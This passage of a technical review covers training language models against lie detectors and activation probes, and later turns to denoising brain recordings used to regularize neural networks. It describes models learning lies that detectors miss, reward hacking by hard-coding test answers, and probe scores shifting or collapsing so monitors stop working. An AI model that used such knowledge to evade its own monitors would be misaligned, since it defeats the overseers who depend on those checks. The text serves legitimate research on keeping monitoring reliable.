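Cundy and Gleave tested this with a second reward model, used as a stand-in for a more capable one. The usual reward model learned only from which answer in each pair had won, a noisy indication of whether the detector had flagged the lie. The second learned directly from the assigned rewards of 2, 1 and −1, so it needed fewer examples to learn about the detector's misses. With the second model, GRPO needed a TPR above about 75% to produce a mostly honest model, compared with about 60% with the usual one.

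They also measured how well the second reward model distinguished missed lies from flagged ones. At a TPR of about 60%, it correctly scored about 70% of missed lies and 80% of flagged ones. Out of 100 lies, it would therefore score 28 of the 40 missed ones as missed, along with at most 12 of the 60 flagged ones. The detector catches at most 30% of the lies in this combined group, just below the one-third threshold. A model could therefore gain from telling lies that resemble this group, even though the detector catches 60% of lies overall.

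As the TPR rises, missed lies become rarer and the reward model gets worse at recognizing them. It identified about 55% of them at a TPR of 70% and 35% at 88%. Over the same range, the share of lies in the trained model's answers fell from about 90% to about 25%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such a modest change in the reward model could explain such a large change in behaviour. The formula for the optimum suggests it could, because a small change in g can move the model from mostly honest to mostly lying when β is 0.1. But nobody has measured g in these runs, so this is only a possible explanation.

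### Does a harder search always make the loss sudden?

Cundy and Gleave's results suggest that the steepness of the curve depends on how hard training searches for rewards, as well as on the detector. The comparison of GRPO with DPO supports this, but it isn't a clean test because only GRPO uses a separate reward model and the DPO runs included extra loss terms. The experiments with β are cleaner because they changed only one setting, but they covered only two TPRs, which is too few to show how the curve's shape changed.

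The DPO results also show that a weak penalty isn't enough by itself to make a model lie often. In theory, DPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with the same preferences and the same β. But at a TPR of about 90%, DPO-trained models lied less than 10% of the time even when β was extremely small. A weak penalty lets the model change a lot, but the algorithm still has to find the lies that are rewarded.

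Other work shows that stronger optimization can cause a gradual loss. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers optimized answers against a learned reward model and measured their quality with a separate one. Quality rose and then declined smoothly, both under reinforcement learning and when the researchers chose the best of many samples. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a certain class of methods, true reward changes direction at most once as optimization gets stronger, but the proof doesn't determine how steep any decline is.

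An inaccurate score may cause no decline at all. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is always too high by the same amount. It still ranks every answer correctly, so choosing the best of more samples does no systematic harm.

These results are compatible with Cundy and Gleave's because the horizontal axes differ. The smooth curves follow quality as optimization increases against one fixed reward model, while Cundy and Gleave's curve compares finished runs with different detectors. Two runs with nearly identical detectors can drift smoothly, one toward lying and the other toward honesty, and produce models that behave very differently. The claim about search is therefore plausible where training eventually settles on one of two competing behaviours, such as lying or telling the truth, but it doesn't imply that developers would see a sudden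 change during a run.

### The 2026 replication

Cundy and Gleave tested only DolusChat and expected the turning point to vary between datasets. Their simulated labellers followed a fixed rule and didn't judge whether an answer was useful. The GRPO experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, all of which had already been trained to be honest. The detector's training data came from the same source as the data it labelled.

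Hollinsworth and colleagues kept DolusChat and the simulated labellers but used Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. They trained with CISPO, a variant of GRPO, and adjusted β during training to keep the KL divergence near 0.15. High TPRs again led to mostly honest models, but lying increased more gradually as the TPR fell. At a TPR of 70%, the GPT-4o judge with its original instructions classed 57.5% of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers as lies, compared with more than 85% in the first study. With stricter instructions, which counted more lies of omission, the judge classed 74% as lies.

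Hollinsworth and colleagues think the most important differences were probably how KL divergence was controlled and the reward model's shorter training (two passes over the data instead of four). Their own check weakens the first explanation, because the curve hardly changed when they repeated the runs with a fixed β, even though the KL divergences were very different. The shorter training seems more plausible, because a weaker reward model should be worse at recognizing missed lies. But they didn't test it separately, and several other settings had changed too.

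Larger models didn't make the problem worse, though Cundy and Gleave had feared they might. At a TPR of 99%, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. At TPRs up to 80%, the larger Llama and Qwen reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly, which should have encouraged lying. But the larger reference models lied less to begin with, and the KL penalty kept the trained models close to them. In 12 of 14 sets of experiments, Hollinsworth and colleagues found no significant difference between the effect of the reward model's preference for lies and the effect of the reference model's lying. The analysis is observational, but it fits the formula for the optimum, which contains both quantities.

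They also studied a cheaper version of the method, SOLiD-Defer, which gives every flagged answer a reward of −1 without a review. False alarms then lower the average reward for the truth to 1 − 2·FPR, and with random misses, honesty pays if

TPR > (1 + 2·FPR) / 3

Even an FPR of 50% raises the required TPR only to 67%. This may be why SOLiD-Defer worked about as well as the full method when the detector had a TPR of 99% and an FPR of roughly 50%. In the first study, one model trained this way lied much more at a TPR of 95%, but Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't see that increase.

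In the full method, false alarms don't change the rewards, but each one requires an expensive label. A safe TPR therefore requires many more of these labels when the detector's training data don't match the task. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that, at a TPR of 90%, a detector trained on DolusChat flagged 0.3% of honest answers for Llama and 1.9% for Qwen. Detectors trained on other datasets flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen.

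## Reading a frozen copy or the model in training

Developers usually measure a probe's error rate before training, on text from the original model or from a dataset. Training then changes the text the model writes, and the model may start to tell kinds of lies that the probe misses more often. Training also changes the model's weights, so the same text can produce different activations. Either change can make the earlier error rate inaccurate.

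Some developers keep a frozen copy of the original model, have it process each response that the model in training writes, and run the probe on the copy's activations. The copy's weights never change, so a given text always gets the same score, and only changes in the text can affect the error rate. Other developers run the probe on the model in training, where changes in the weights can also affect the error rate.

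| | Original model's activations | Trained model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| **Text from before training** | Error measured at the start | Effect of changed activations |
| **Text from the trained model** | Effect of changed text | Error with both changes |

Changes in the text can be enough to ruin a detector, as happened to Jiang and colleagues' word-frequency detector, which never used activations.

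The choice also affects how training can lower the probe's score. Let π(x) be the probability that the model writes response x, and ψ(x) the probe's score for it. The average score is the sum of π(x)ψ(x) over all responses. After a small change in the weights, the average changes by approximately

Σ ψ(x)·Δπ(x) + Σ π(x)·Δψ(x)

The left sum comes from the model writing different responses, and the right sum comes from the same responses getting different scores. If the probe reads a frozen copy, the right sum is always zero. If the probe reads the model in training and its score is a reward, the right sum can change, but only as a side effect, because the algorithm computes no gradient through the probe. If the score is instead a term in the loss, the algorithm optimizes the right sum directly.

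A frozen copy probably suits properties that don't depend on who wrote the text, such as whether a factual claim is false, better than those that do, such as whether the claim is a lie. Whether it is a lie depends on what the writer believes, and the frozen copy's activations may not reflect something that the trained model has learned since the copy was made.

### A frozen copy that worked

The most favourable result comes from Prasad and colleagues, who trained Gemma-3-12B to deal with facts it had made up. One probe flags doubtful claims in a response, and the model then decides whether to keep, correct or retract each one. Two other probes score the corrections and retractions, and those scores are the main part of the reward. During training, all three probes read a frozen copy of the original model.

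After 360 updates, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. This figure uses best-of-32 sampling, in which the model drafts 32 responses to each flagged claim. Among the drafts that take the most common action, the system uses the one with the highest probe score. The reduction has three parts.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
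| Inserting corrections into a response makes the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions repair false claims | 13 |

Only 10 of the 58 points come from a change in how the model writes without help. The other 48 require the probes to keep running after training, and some of those don't require training on the reward. Figures in the paper's appendix imply that the untrained model, with the same probes and one draft per claim, has about 31% fewer hallucinations. The trained model with one draft has about 57% fewer. Training on the reward therefore accounts for roughly 25 of the 58 points, and best-of-32 sampling for one or two.

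The probe that judges whether a claim is false had an AUROC of 0.94 in validation. When Prasad and colleagues ran it on the trained model's own text and activations, without inserting corrections, 88% of its flags were right and it caught 61% of false claims. The same appendix implies that the probe caught about 62% of the untrained model's false claims, so training probably doesn't explain the low catch rate. The cause is more likely the threshold, or that the probe now had to judge passages another probe had picked out. With corrections inserted, the catch rate did fall, from 62% to 56%.

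Prasad and colleagues also checked calibration (whether, for example, about 70% of claims scored 0.7 were false) and found a close match on validation data. Calibration matters for the reward probes because the reward depends on the score itself rather than a yes-or-no verdict. If the scores are calibrated, the average score equals the true success rate. However, a probe calibrated on the original model's text may not stay calibrated as the text changes.

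### Was the model exploiting the reward?

If the model had learned to score well on the probes without fixing its claims, a separate grader should have found little improvement. Prasad and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search as that grader. With one draft per claim and corrections inserted, the share of correctly flagged claims that the model successfully corrected or retracted rose from about 21% to 56%. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made about as many factual claims per response as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it hadn't simply become vaguer. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs, Gemini chose the trained model's response 50.9% of the time.

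This is good evidence, but Gemini had also labelled the probes' training data, using the same instructions and tools. If its labels were consistently wrong for some kind of correction, the probes would have rewarded that mistake and the final test would not have detected it. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

The false alarms did have an effect, because a model that kept a flagged claim got no reward for it, even if the claim was true. Before training, the model kept 29% to 44% of the true claims that the probe had wrongly flagged. Afterwards, it kept almost none. With best-of-32 sampling, the model spoiled about 0.9 true claims per response and repaired about 3.1 false ones. The 58% figure already accounts for the spoiled claims, but with a less precise probe, the harm could have outweighed the benefit.

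Prasad and colleagues credit the frozen copy with making it easier to learn the intended behaviour than to evade the probes, though they say further training could change this. They didn't train a second model on readings from its own activations, so it is unclear how much the frozen copy contributed. Other safeguards may have helped. A language model gave low or zero rewards to unreadable or vague corrections, training included a KL penalty, and differences between probe scores above 0.95 did not affect the reward.

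A small, unreviewed student project shows that a probe with a high AUROC can still fail as a training reward. In their Stanford course report, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles. Their probe distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.98. When its score was the only reward, accuracy fell from 57% to 32% in 100 updates, while the average probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.99. The probe read a reference copy of the model, but they reloaded that copy from the latest checkpoint each round, so training could change both the text and the activations.

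Accuracy held up when the reward was the probe's score multiplied by that of an exact answer checker, which capped the reward for a wrong answer at a tenth of the maximum. It also held up when the checker supplied the reward and the probe only chose which answers to train on. Both methods need an exact checker, and developers often turn to probes because they don't have one.

### Scores that shift and scores that merge

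*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests the riskier arrangement, in which the probe reads the model in training and the loss includes its score. The researchers used Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refused harmful requests. (They call a probe "frozen" when its weights are fixed, even though the model underneath it is changing, which is the opposite of using a frozen copy of the model.)

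With a fixed probe, the probe's part of the loss fell to zero, but the models still scored above 0.40 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless responses had moved together, so both groups ended up on the safe side of the threshold. A new probe could still separate the two groups about as well as before training.

A shift like this can reduce J to almost zero without changing AUROC. For example, this could happen if every score fell by the same amount for the detector from the beginning, which has a TPR of 80%, an FPR of 5% and normally distributed scores.

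| Fall in scores (standard deviations) | TPR | FPR | J | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 5% | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 44% | 0.4% | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.01% | 0.12 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 2% | below 0.01% | 0.02 | 0.96 |

A developer who tracked only AUROC would not notice this shift. Lowering the threshold by the same amount would restore the original J, at least until further training moved the scores again. If the two groups of scores merge instead, d′ falls and no threshold can restore the old performance.

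To fix this, the researchers refitted the probe after every update by running the same labelled texts through the current model. The refitted probes rotated by up to about 90° during training, and harmfulness fell substantially. In a separate experiment, they trained Qwen3-14B against refitted deception probes. On MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure, the model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with the best set of probes.

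The honesty result is more convincing than the harmfulness result because the Qwen model's answers stayed coherent, while many of the less harmful responses, especially from Mistral, were broken text. Refitting corrects only for changes in activations, because the labelled texts stay the same. If the model started to tell a new kind of lie, those texts wouldn't include any examples of it.

Activations don't always move this much. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) used a probe in the reward and then ran 553 fixed, labelled responses through the trained models. After up to 720 updates, the probe still flagged nearly all the hacks, with few false alarms. In a similar comparison, Wong and colleagues found that some probes' scores had dropped. Neither comparison shows how well a probe would detect hacks that the model invented during training.

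### Detectors kept out of training

Some developers train against one detector and reserve another to check the result. A 2026 experiment tested whether the reserved detector stays accurate. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems that it could pass by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. They subtracted one detector's suspicion score from the reward, usually at full weight, and tracked how the other detectors performed.

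They used two language models as judges, a weaker one with an initial AUROC of 0.90 and a stronger one with 0.99. Each judged either the final output alone or the output with the model's written reasoning. They also used two probes that read a frozen copy of the original model, so any loss of probe accuracy came from changes in the text.

In one run, they trained against the weaker judge. The stronger judge, which read both reasoning and output, was not used in training, but its d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25 and its AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810. It still scored hacks high, but it had begun to score honest solutions high too. If the scores were normal with equal variance, the best J at any threshold would have fallen from 0.94 to 0.47, below the break-even point of 0.65 calculated earlier for Wong and colleagues' coding task. Both probes and the weaker judge ended the run with a d′ of about zero.

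That was an extreme case. More often across the runs, hacks received lower scores but remained distinguishable from honest work. The researchers infer that a reserved detector could often remain useful if developers chose a new threshold after training. A new threshold would not have helped the detectors whose d′ fell to zero.

Most detectors lost some accuracy even when the model trained without any penalty. After subtracting this loss, the researchers found that training against a probe lowered the d′ of all the judges, and training against the weaker judge lowered the d′ of the probes, but training against the stronger judge tended to improve the other detectors. These patterns are tentative because the researchers ran only a few dozen experiments with one model and one task, and the error bars were wide. They also couldn't explain why some reserved detectors lost more accuracy than the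 one used in training. Researchers can't yet predict which pairs of detectors will fail together.

### How well probes carry over to updated models

Ordinary fine-tuning can also make a probe out of date. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, the change was −0.015 to +0.053.

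Geometry explains part of this. If scatter is equal in every dimension, as assumed earlier, a 35° rotation leaves a probe with 82% of its d′, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 to about 0.89. The probes did better on the models trained on reasoning, where they kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, possibly because some of the rotation was in directions that the probes ignore.

Thresholds carried over poorly between datasets, even with the model unchanged. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in the first dataset caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the second.

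Tsatsos also tested the probes on models that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning, and their AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these models out of the main results because their activations were nearly identical to the originals, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, so they couldn't show whether probes still work after a model changes. One of Prasad and colleagues' checks may have the same problem. Their reward probes chose equally good corrections whether they used the original model's activations or the trained model's, but this could mean that the activations had hardly changed.

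*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports much larger losses. Duan trained four kinds of safety probe on two models, then fine-tuned the models and tested the probes on the same prompts. Depending on the fine-tuning method, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of the tests, and about 14% of the tests ended below 0.70. Storing the weights at lower precision did little damage. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that fine-tuning did more damage than lower precision, with a drop of 8.1 points in one case after fine-tuning for refusals.

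The choice of property may explain much of the disagreement. Across all of Duan's updates, probes for private information had a large drop in 57% of tests, while probes for requests that a model should refuse had one in only 8%. The refusal probes used XSTest, the dataset on which Tsatsos trained every probe, so Tsatsos may have tested an unusually stable property.

Duan repaired the damaged probes without new labels. The method runs the same unlabelled prompts through the original and the updated model, fits a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. It repaired all 111 damaged cases in the repair test, so the information was still present but in a different form. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes matched to a model still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps, and that realignment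 could recover the reading. Rotating the activations back recovered only about half of what was lost, and recovering the rest required a more general linear map.

These repairs don't help when the text changes in a way the probe never handled well. They are also less certain to work when training rewards low probe scores, which none of Duan's updates did.

### Measuring error on the current model's outputs

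The break-even calculations require the probe's J on the current model's responses, measured with the same activations that supply the training signal. To estimate it, developers can have a trusted grader label a random sample of those responses, then compare the labels with the probe's outputs. The sample has to include responses the probe didn't flag, because checking only flagged ones measures precision but not how much the probe misses.

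If developers run the same sample through both the frozen copy and the current model, the results also suggest what to fix.

| Result on the current model's responses | Likely cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC is still high, but J has fallen | Scores have shifted | Choose a new threshold |
| The probe works on the frozen copy but not on the current model | Activations have changed | Realign or refit the probe, or read the frozen copy |
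| The probe fails on both | Text has changed | Label new responses and retrain the probe |

Labelling takes the most effort. With 100 bad responses in the sample, an estimated TPR of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If 10% of responses are bad, finding 100 takes about 1,000 labels. In the coding task described earlier, the untrained model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses, so finding 100 examples would take about 110,000 labels. Early in a run, developers may have to rely on bad responses from previous runs, which may not resemble those that appear later in the current run.

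A single measurement partway through training is unlikely to be enough. In Yeung and Ramaswamy's run, the probe's score and the true accuracy were close at update 30 but 16 points apart by update 40. Prasad and colleagues' model successfully handled about 53% of correctly flagged claims at update 60 and only 31% at update 96, before improving again. But if developers check often and keep adjusting the training run until the check looks good, they are optimizing against the check too, and it needs fresh labels or a different grader to remain independent.

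## Cleaning a reading before training on it

Developers can also reduce the error in a reading before training on it, either by averaging several readings or by fitting a denoiser, a model that predicts what the reading would have been without noise. Averaging removes only errors that differ between readings. A denoiser can remove more error with fewer readings, but it adds errors of its own. Most of the evidence comes from brain recordings, where a large part of the error is random noise.

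### Averaging repeated readings

Suppose that researchers record a neuron's response to many images. Let S be the variance in the responses that comes from differences between the images, and N the variance that comes from noise. The reliability of a single reading is the share of variance that comes from the images:

ρ = S / (S + N)

If the researchers show each image k times and average the responses, S stays the same. N falls to N/k, provided that the noise is independent from one repeat to the next. The reliability of the average is then

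kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

which is known as the Spearman–Brown formula. A reliability of 0.40 for one reading becomes 0.73 for four and 0.87 for ten. The first three extra readings add 0.33 and the next six add only 0.14. When recording time is limited, each repeat also takes the place of a new image.

Averaging repeated readings can't remove an error that recurs in every one. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) distinguishes noise between trials from the error that comes from recording only a few of the neurons in a brain area. Averaging over trials reduces the noise, but every trial records the same few neurons, so the sampling error remains. Kang and colleagues show that this error makes a brain area look systematically less similar to an artificial network than it is.

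Because a fixed probe repeats its errors exactly, developers can gain from averaging only if they combine different detectors.

### Averaging several detectors

Suppose that k detectors have errors with variance σ², and that the errors of any two detectors have correlation c. The sum of the errors has variance kσ² + k(k − 1)cσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

σ²(c + (1 − c)/k)

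Adding detectors shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below cσ². The table shows the resulting AUROCs for detectors that each have a d′ of 1.5, assuming normally distributed scores.

| Correlation between errors | One detector | Four | Ten | Unlimited number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.98 | above 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
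| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Probes on the same model probably share many errors, especially if developers train them on the same examples. Averaging probes that mistake compliance for honesty, like some of those that von Klinski and colleagues tested, would give a steadier score with the same bias. Using several probes can still help. In the experiment that refitted deception probes throughout training, the model became more honest with the best set of probes than with a single linear probe. That comparison somewhat favours sets of probes because it uses only the best one.

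The correlation between the detectors' errors measured before training may also underestimate the correlation during training. Training against the detectors' average score favours responses that many of them miss, and as those responses become more common, the detectors' errors on the model's current output become more correlated. Averaging is therefore safer for a fixed set of recordings than for a penalty that a model can learn to evade.

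### Denoising recordings from mice

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) ran the clearest test of cleaning in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, because they trained on both the raw and the cleaned version of the same mouse brain recordings. They wanted an image classifier to cope better with noisy images, as animals do, so they trained it to treat two images as similar when a mouse's brain does.

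Mice looked at 5,100 greyscale photographs for half a second each while a microscope recorded about 8,000 cells at once in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. The mice saw 100 of the images ten times each, which let Li and colleagues measure noise, and saw the other 5,000 only once to add variety.

They first gave each cell a reliability weight

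w = σ/η

where σ² is the variance of the cell's average response from image to image, and η² is the average variance between repeats of the same image. In the notation used for averaging, w² is approximately S/N. A cell that responds differently each time the mouse sees the same picture gets a small weight, however strong its responses are.

To compare two images, they multiplied each cell's response by its weight, subtracted the average response over all images, and scaled the resulting list of numbers to length 1. The similarity of the images is the dot product of their lists, which is 1 if the lists are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

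For the 100 repeated images, Li and colleagues averaged similarities over every combination of repeats to get a reference. Similarities from single presentations correlated at only 0.39 with this reference. They were too noisy for the team's purpose, and the other 5,000 images had no repeats to average.

They therefore trained a small network with three convolutional layers to predict each cell's response from the image, the position and size of the mouse's pupil, and the mouse's running speed. They then recalculated the similarities from the predicted responses, giving less weight to cells that the network predicted poorly. The correlation with the reference rose to 0.73.

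A model trained on noisy responses can be more accurate than the responses themselves, because the noise in a cell's response has no consistent relation to the image, and a network with limited freedom mostly learns the part that does. In effect, it averages over related images instead of over repeats. If the reference were free of noise, the reliability of a single-presentation similarity would be 0.39², or 0.15. By the Spearman–Brown formula, matching the denoiser would then take about six repeats of every image, or about 30,000 presentations instead of 5,000.

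The classifier learned its task and the similarities together. Its loss was

L = L_task + α·L_similarity

with, for each pair of images,

L_similarity = [arctanh(S_classifier) − arctanh(S_mouse)]²

The arctanh function stretches differences between values close to 1 or −1. Li and colleagues calculated S_classifier from five of the classifier's layers, with weights learned during training. Usually one early layer ended up with all of the weight. The classifier's task was to sort small greyscale pictures, different from the ones the mice had seen, into ten categories.

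At the highest level of image noise, the classifier trained with denoised similarities was about 50% accurate, compared with about 20% for an ordinary classifier and 10% for guessing. It lost a little accuracy on clean images. Training with the raw similarities also improved accuracy on noisy images, but by much less.

Li and colleagues give three reasons for the difference. The denoiser always gives the same output for the same input, which removes the random part of the response. They restricted it heavily during training, so its predictions are more likely to reflect features the cells respond to reliably. It also accounts for eye and body movements, so it can separate the response to the image from the effects of, for example, the mouse running.

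Denoising may also help for a simpler reason. Noise increases the magnitude of each list of responses without making two lists more alike, so it pulls every raw similarity toward zero. This error has the same direction for most pairs, so it doesn't cancel out over many examples. The denoised similarities covered a wider range than the reference, which Li and colleagues consider an advantage for training. Training on raw similarities stretched to the same range would show how much of the benefit came from undoing this shrinkage.

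### Whether the benefit came from the mice

A denoiser replaces random errors with systematic ones. Its predictions depend on the image, so its mistakes do too, and they may not average out over more images of the same kind. The strongest version of this objection is that Li and colleagues' classifier learned mostly from another artificial network and little from the mice.

Two controls tested this. One shuffled the similarities, which kept the values but assigned them to the wrong pairs of images. The other took similarities from a layer of VGG19, a standard image classifier. Earlier work had found that layer most similar to V1. Both controls improved accuracy on noisy images, but less than the denoised recordings did.

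The table gives results for adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image calculated to make a classifier fail. It shows the median size of the smallest change that worked, so higher numbers are better.

| Similarities used in training | Largest change to any pixel | Overall change (L2 distance) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| VGG19 | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
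| Denoised mouse recordings | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

Imitating VGG19 worked less well than imitating the mice, which counts against the strongest form of the objection, that imitating any competent image network is enough. But the shuffled similarities, which contain no information about how mice see particular images, produced about half of the improvement. Li and colleagues did not test the raw recordings against these attacks.

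Neither control reproduces the structure that the denoiser may have added. VGG19 is a much larger network trained to name objects. A stricter control would fit the same denoiser to artificial cells that are as noisy as the real ones but respond to something simple, such as a blurred copy of the image.

Blur is a plausible candidate because mice see little fine detail, and random pixel noise consists largely of fine detail. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that filtering out fine detail made classifiers more accurate on images with added noise or blur, and less accurate on images with fog or altered contrast. The mouse recordings may have taught the classifier to ignore fine detail. That would be a real signal from the brain, but a developer could get the same effect with a filter.

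Kang and colleagues' correction for small samples of neurons raises a similar problem. It estimates how similar two representations would look if researchers could record every neuron, but this requires an assumption about how the variance in the responses is spread over different patterns of activity. They assume a power law, in which each successive pattern accounts for less variance by a fixed rule. The correction worked well on recordings from monkeys, but when the recordings contain too little information, the estimate depends more on the assumption.

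### When shuffled recordings work as well

Other studies show why a shuffled control is necessary. In *Improved object recognition using neural networks trained to mimic the brain's statistical properties*, Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues (2019) trained a small classifier to match similarities from monkey V1. Electrodes recorded an average of 39 neurons at a time while the anaesthetised monkeys viewed 270 natural images. Matching the recordings improved accuracy on new images modestly but consistently.

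Federer and colleagues then shuffled each neuron's responses across the images, which preserved how often the neuron gave each response but removed any connection to what the monkey saw. Accuracy was almost as high as with the real recordings. They also measured how often the classifier's mistakes fell in the right general group, such as mistaking a hamster for a mouse. The share was 22.8% without recordings and 23.9% with either real or shuffled ones. Random numbers with the same mean and variance as the recordings gave 23.7%, but random numbers with a different mean gave 22.6%, no better than using no recordings.

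They suggest that the network learns from the recordings how varied its activations should be. Many techniques that constrain a network during training can improve its accuracy on new images, and training on shuffled recordings may do the same. Shao and colleagues similarly raised a model's maths scores with random rewards, so better performance after training does not show that the training signal was informative.

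Cleaner recordings did not change this result. *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs Using a Deep CCA Neural Data Regularizer* (Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues, 2022) used the same monkey data but averaged each response over 20 repeats. It also replaced the similarity loss with canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted sums of the network's features and of the neurons' responses that rise and fall together. This analysis can give unreliable neurons small weights, which Federer and colleagues' method did not allow.

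With real recordings, accuracy rose from 47.4% to 52.3%, but shuffled recordings came within 0.4 points of that. At least 4.5 of the 4.9 points therefore didn't depend on matching images to the correct responses. (With ResNet-50, a stronger classifier, the best gain from real recordings was only about half a point.) But under moderate adversarial attacks, the real recordings protected the classifier better than the shuffled ones.

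In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) recorded 458 V1 neurons in two awake monkeys, with 24,000 images for training. Like Li and colleagues, they fitted a predictive model, but they used it to generate responses to 100,000 images from the classification task. A classifier trained both to name objects and to predict these responses did better than an ordinary classifier on 9 of 14 kinds of image distortion. When the responses were shuffled, the classifier did no better than the ordinary one.

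| Study | What the researchers measured | Real recordings | Shuffled recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federer and colleagues | Accuracy on clean images | Small gain | Almost the same gain |
| Pirlot and colleagues | Accuracy on clean images | +4.9 points | At least +4.5 points |
| Pirlot and colleagues | Resistance to moderate attacks | Gain | Smaller gain |
| Li and colleagues | Resistance to attacks | Gain | About half the gain |
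| Safarani and colleagues | Accuracy on distorted images | Gain on 9 of 14 distortions | No gain |

The results seem to differ mainly because the studies measured different outcomes. Almost any target with suitable statistics improved accuracy on clean images, but resistance to noise, distortion or attack depended more on pairing images with the correct responses. Pirlot and colleagues saw both patterns in the same networks, so differences in the recordings can't fully explain the disagreement. Safarani and colleagues also had many more images and used denoised responses, so the correct pairing could contribute more.

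Their result doesn't settle whether the benefit depended on brain data. There were gains for noise, blur and digital distortions such as compression, but none for weather effects such as fog, which is roughly what one would expect from a network that ignores fine detail. They also didn't train a classifier on the raw recordings, so we can't tell how much the denoiser helped.

For a fair comparison, the training weight for a shuffled control should be tuned separately. Pirlot and colleagues found that shuffled recordings worked best at a higher weight than real ones, so using the same weight for both would have made the real recordings look more valuable. Developers could run the same check on a probe by shuffling its scores among responses before training. If the model improves as much as it does with the unshuffled scores, the improvement doesn't come from the probe's information.

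### Speech models tuned on brain recordings

Researchers have since applied the idea to language, with somewhat better evidence that the signal matters. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) trained three speech models to predict fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. To clean the data, they used a story that participants heard several times to estimate what fraction of the signal at each point in the brain was explainable, then discarded every point where it was below 0.4. This is a cruder version of Li and colleagues' weights, since each point is either kept or dropped.

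Brain-tuning improved performance on almost every speech task tested, except emotion recognition. Tuning on recordings cut into blocks and put in the wrong order did not help, so the pairing between sound and brain response mattered here, even for ordinary task performance.

A larger study, *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (Moussa and Toneva, October 2025), tested whether it is better to average different people's recordings. Moussa and Toneva tuned models on recordings from three people who had each listened to about 16 hours of stories. The tuned models needed about a fifth as much data from each new person to predict that person's brain responses as well as the original models did. Alignment, the correlation between predicted and actual brain responses, rose by up to 50%.

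Updating the model on each person's response in turn worked better than averaging the three responses first. Moussa and Toneva suggest that averaging may discard informative differences between people. That can't be the full story, because they used a squared-error loss and the same output layer for everyone. For a prediction f and responses y₁, y₂ and y₃ with average ȳ,

(f − y₁)² + (f − y₂)² + (f − y₃)² = 3(f − ȳ)² + a constant

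Both methods therefore pull the prediction toward the average response. The advantage more likely comes from how training proceeds, since updating on each person separately gives three updates instead of the one that averaging gives.

The 2025 study has no shuffled control. The closest substitute is a speech model tuned on the internal representations of Llama 2, a text model. On two speech tasks, the brain-tuned model matched this one when there was enough data but did not beat it. The brain-tuned model was better at predicting brain responses. For a developer who cares only about the speech tasks, tuning on a text model provides the same improvement much more cheaply.

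### Better alignment, lower accuracy

Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) also found a loss of accuracy in the broadest comparison so far, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*. They fine-tuned image classifiers on six sets of brain recordings while continuing to train them on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Their main model's average alignment over all the test recordings rose from 0.529 to 0.535, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Accuracy fell with all six sets, and four other models showed the same trade-off.

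The small gain in alignment seems to come from the signal. When Gokce and colleagues shuffled the pairing between images and recordings, alignment fell, even on recordings from other datasets. Alignment also kept rising with the number of recordings in five of the six datasets. The exception was an EEG dataset in which each person saw every training image once, and they attribute the exception to noise in that dataset.

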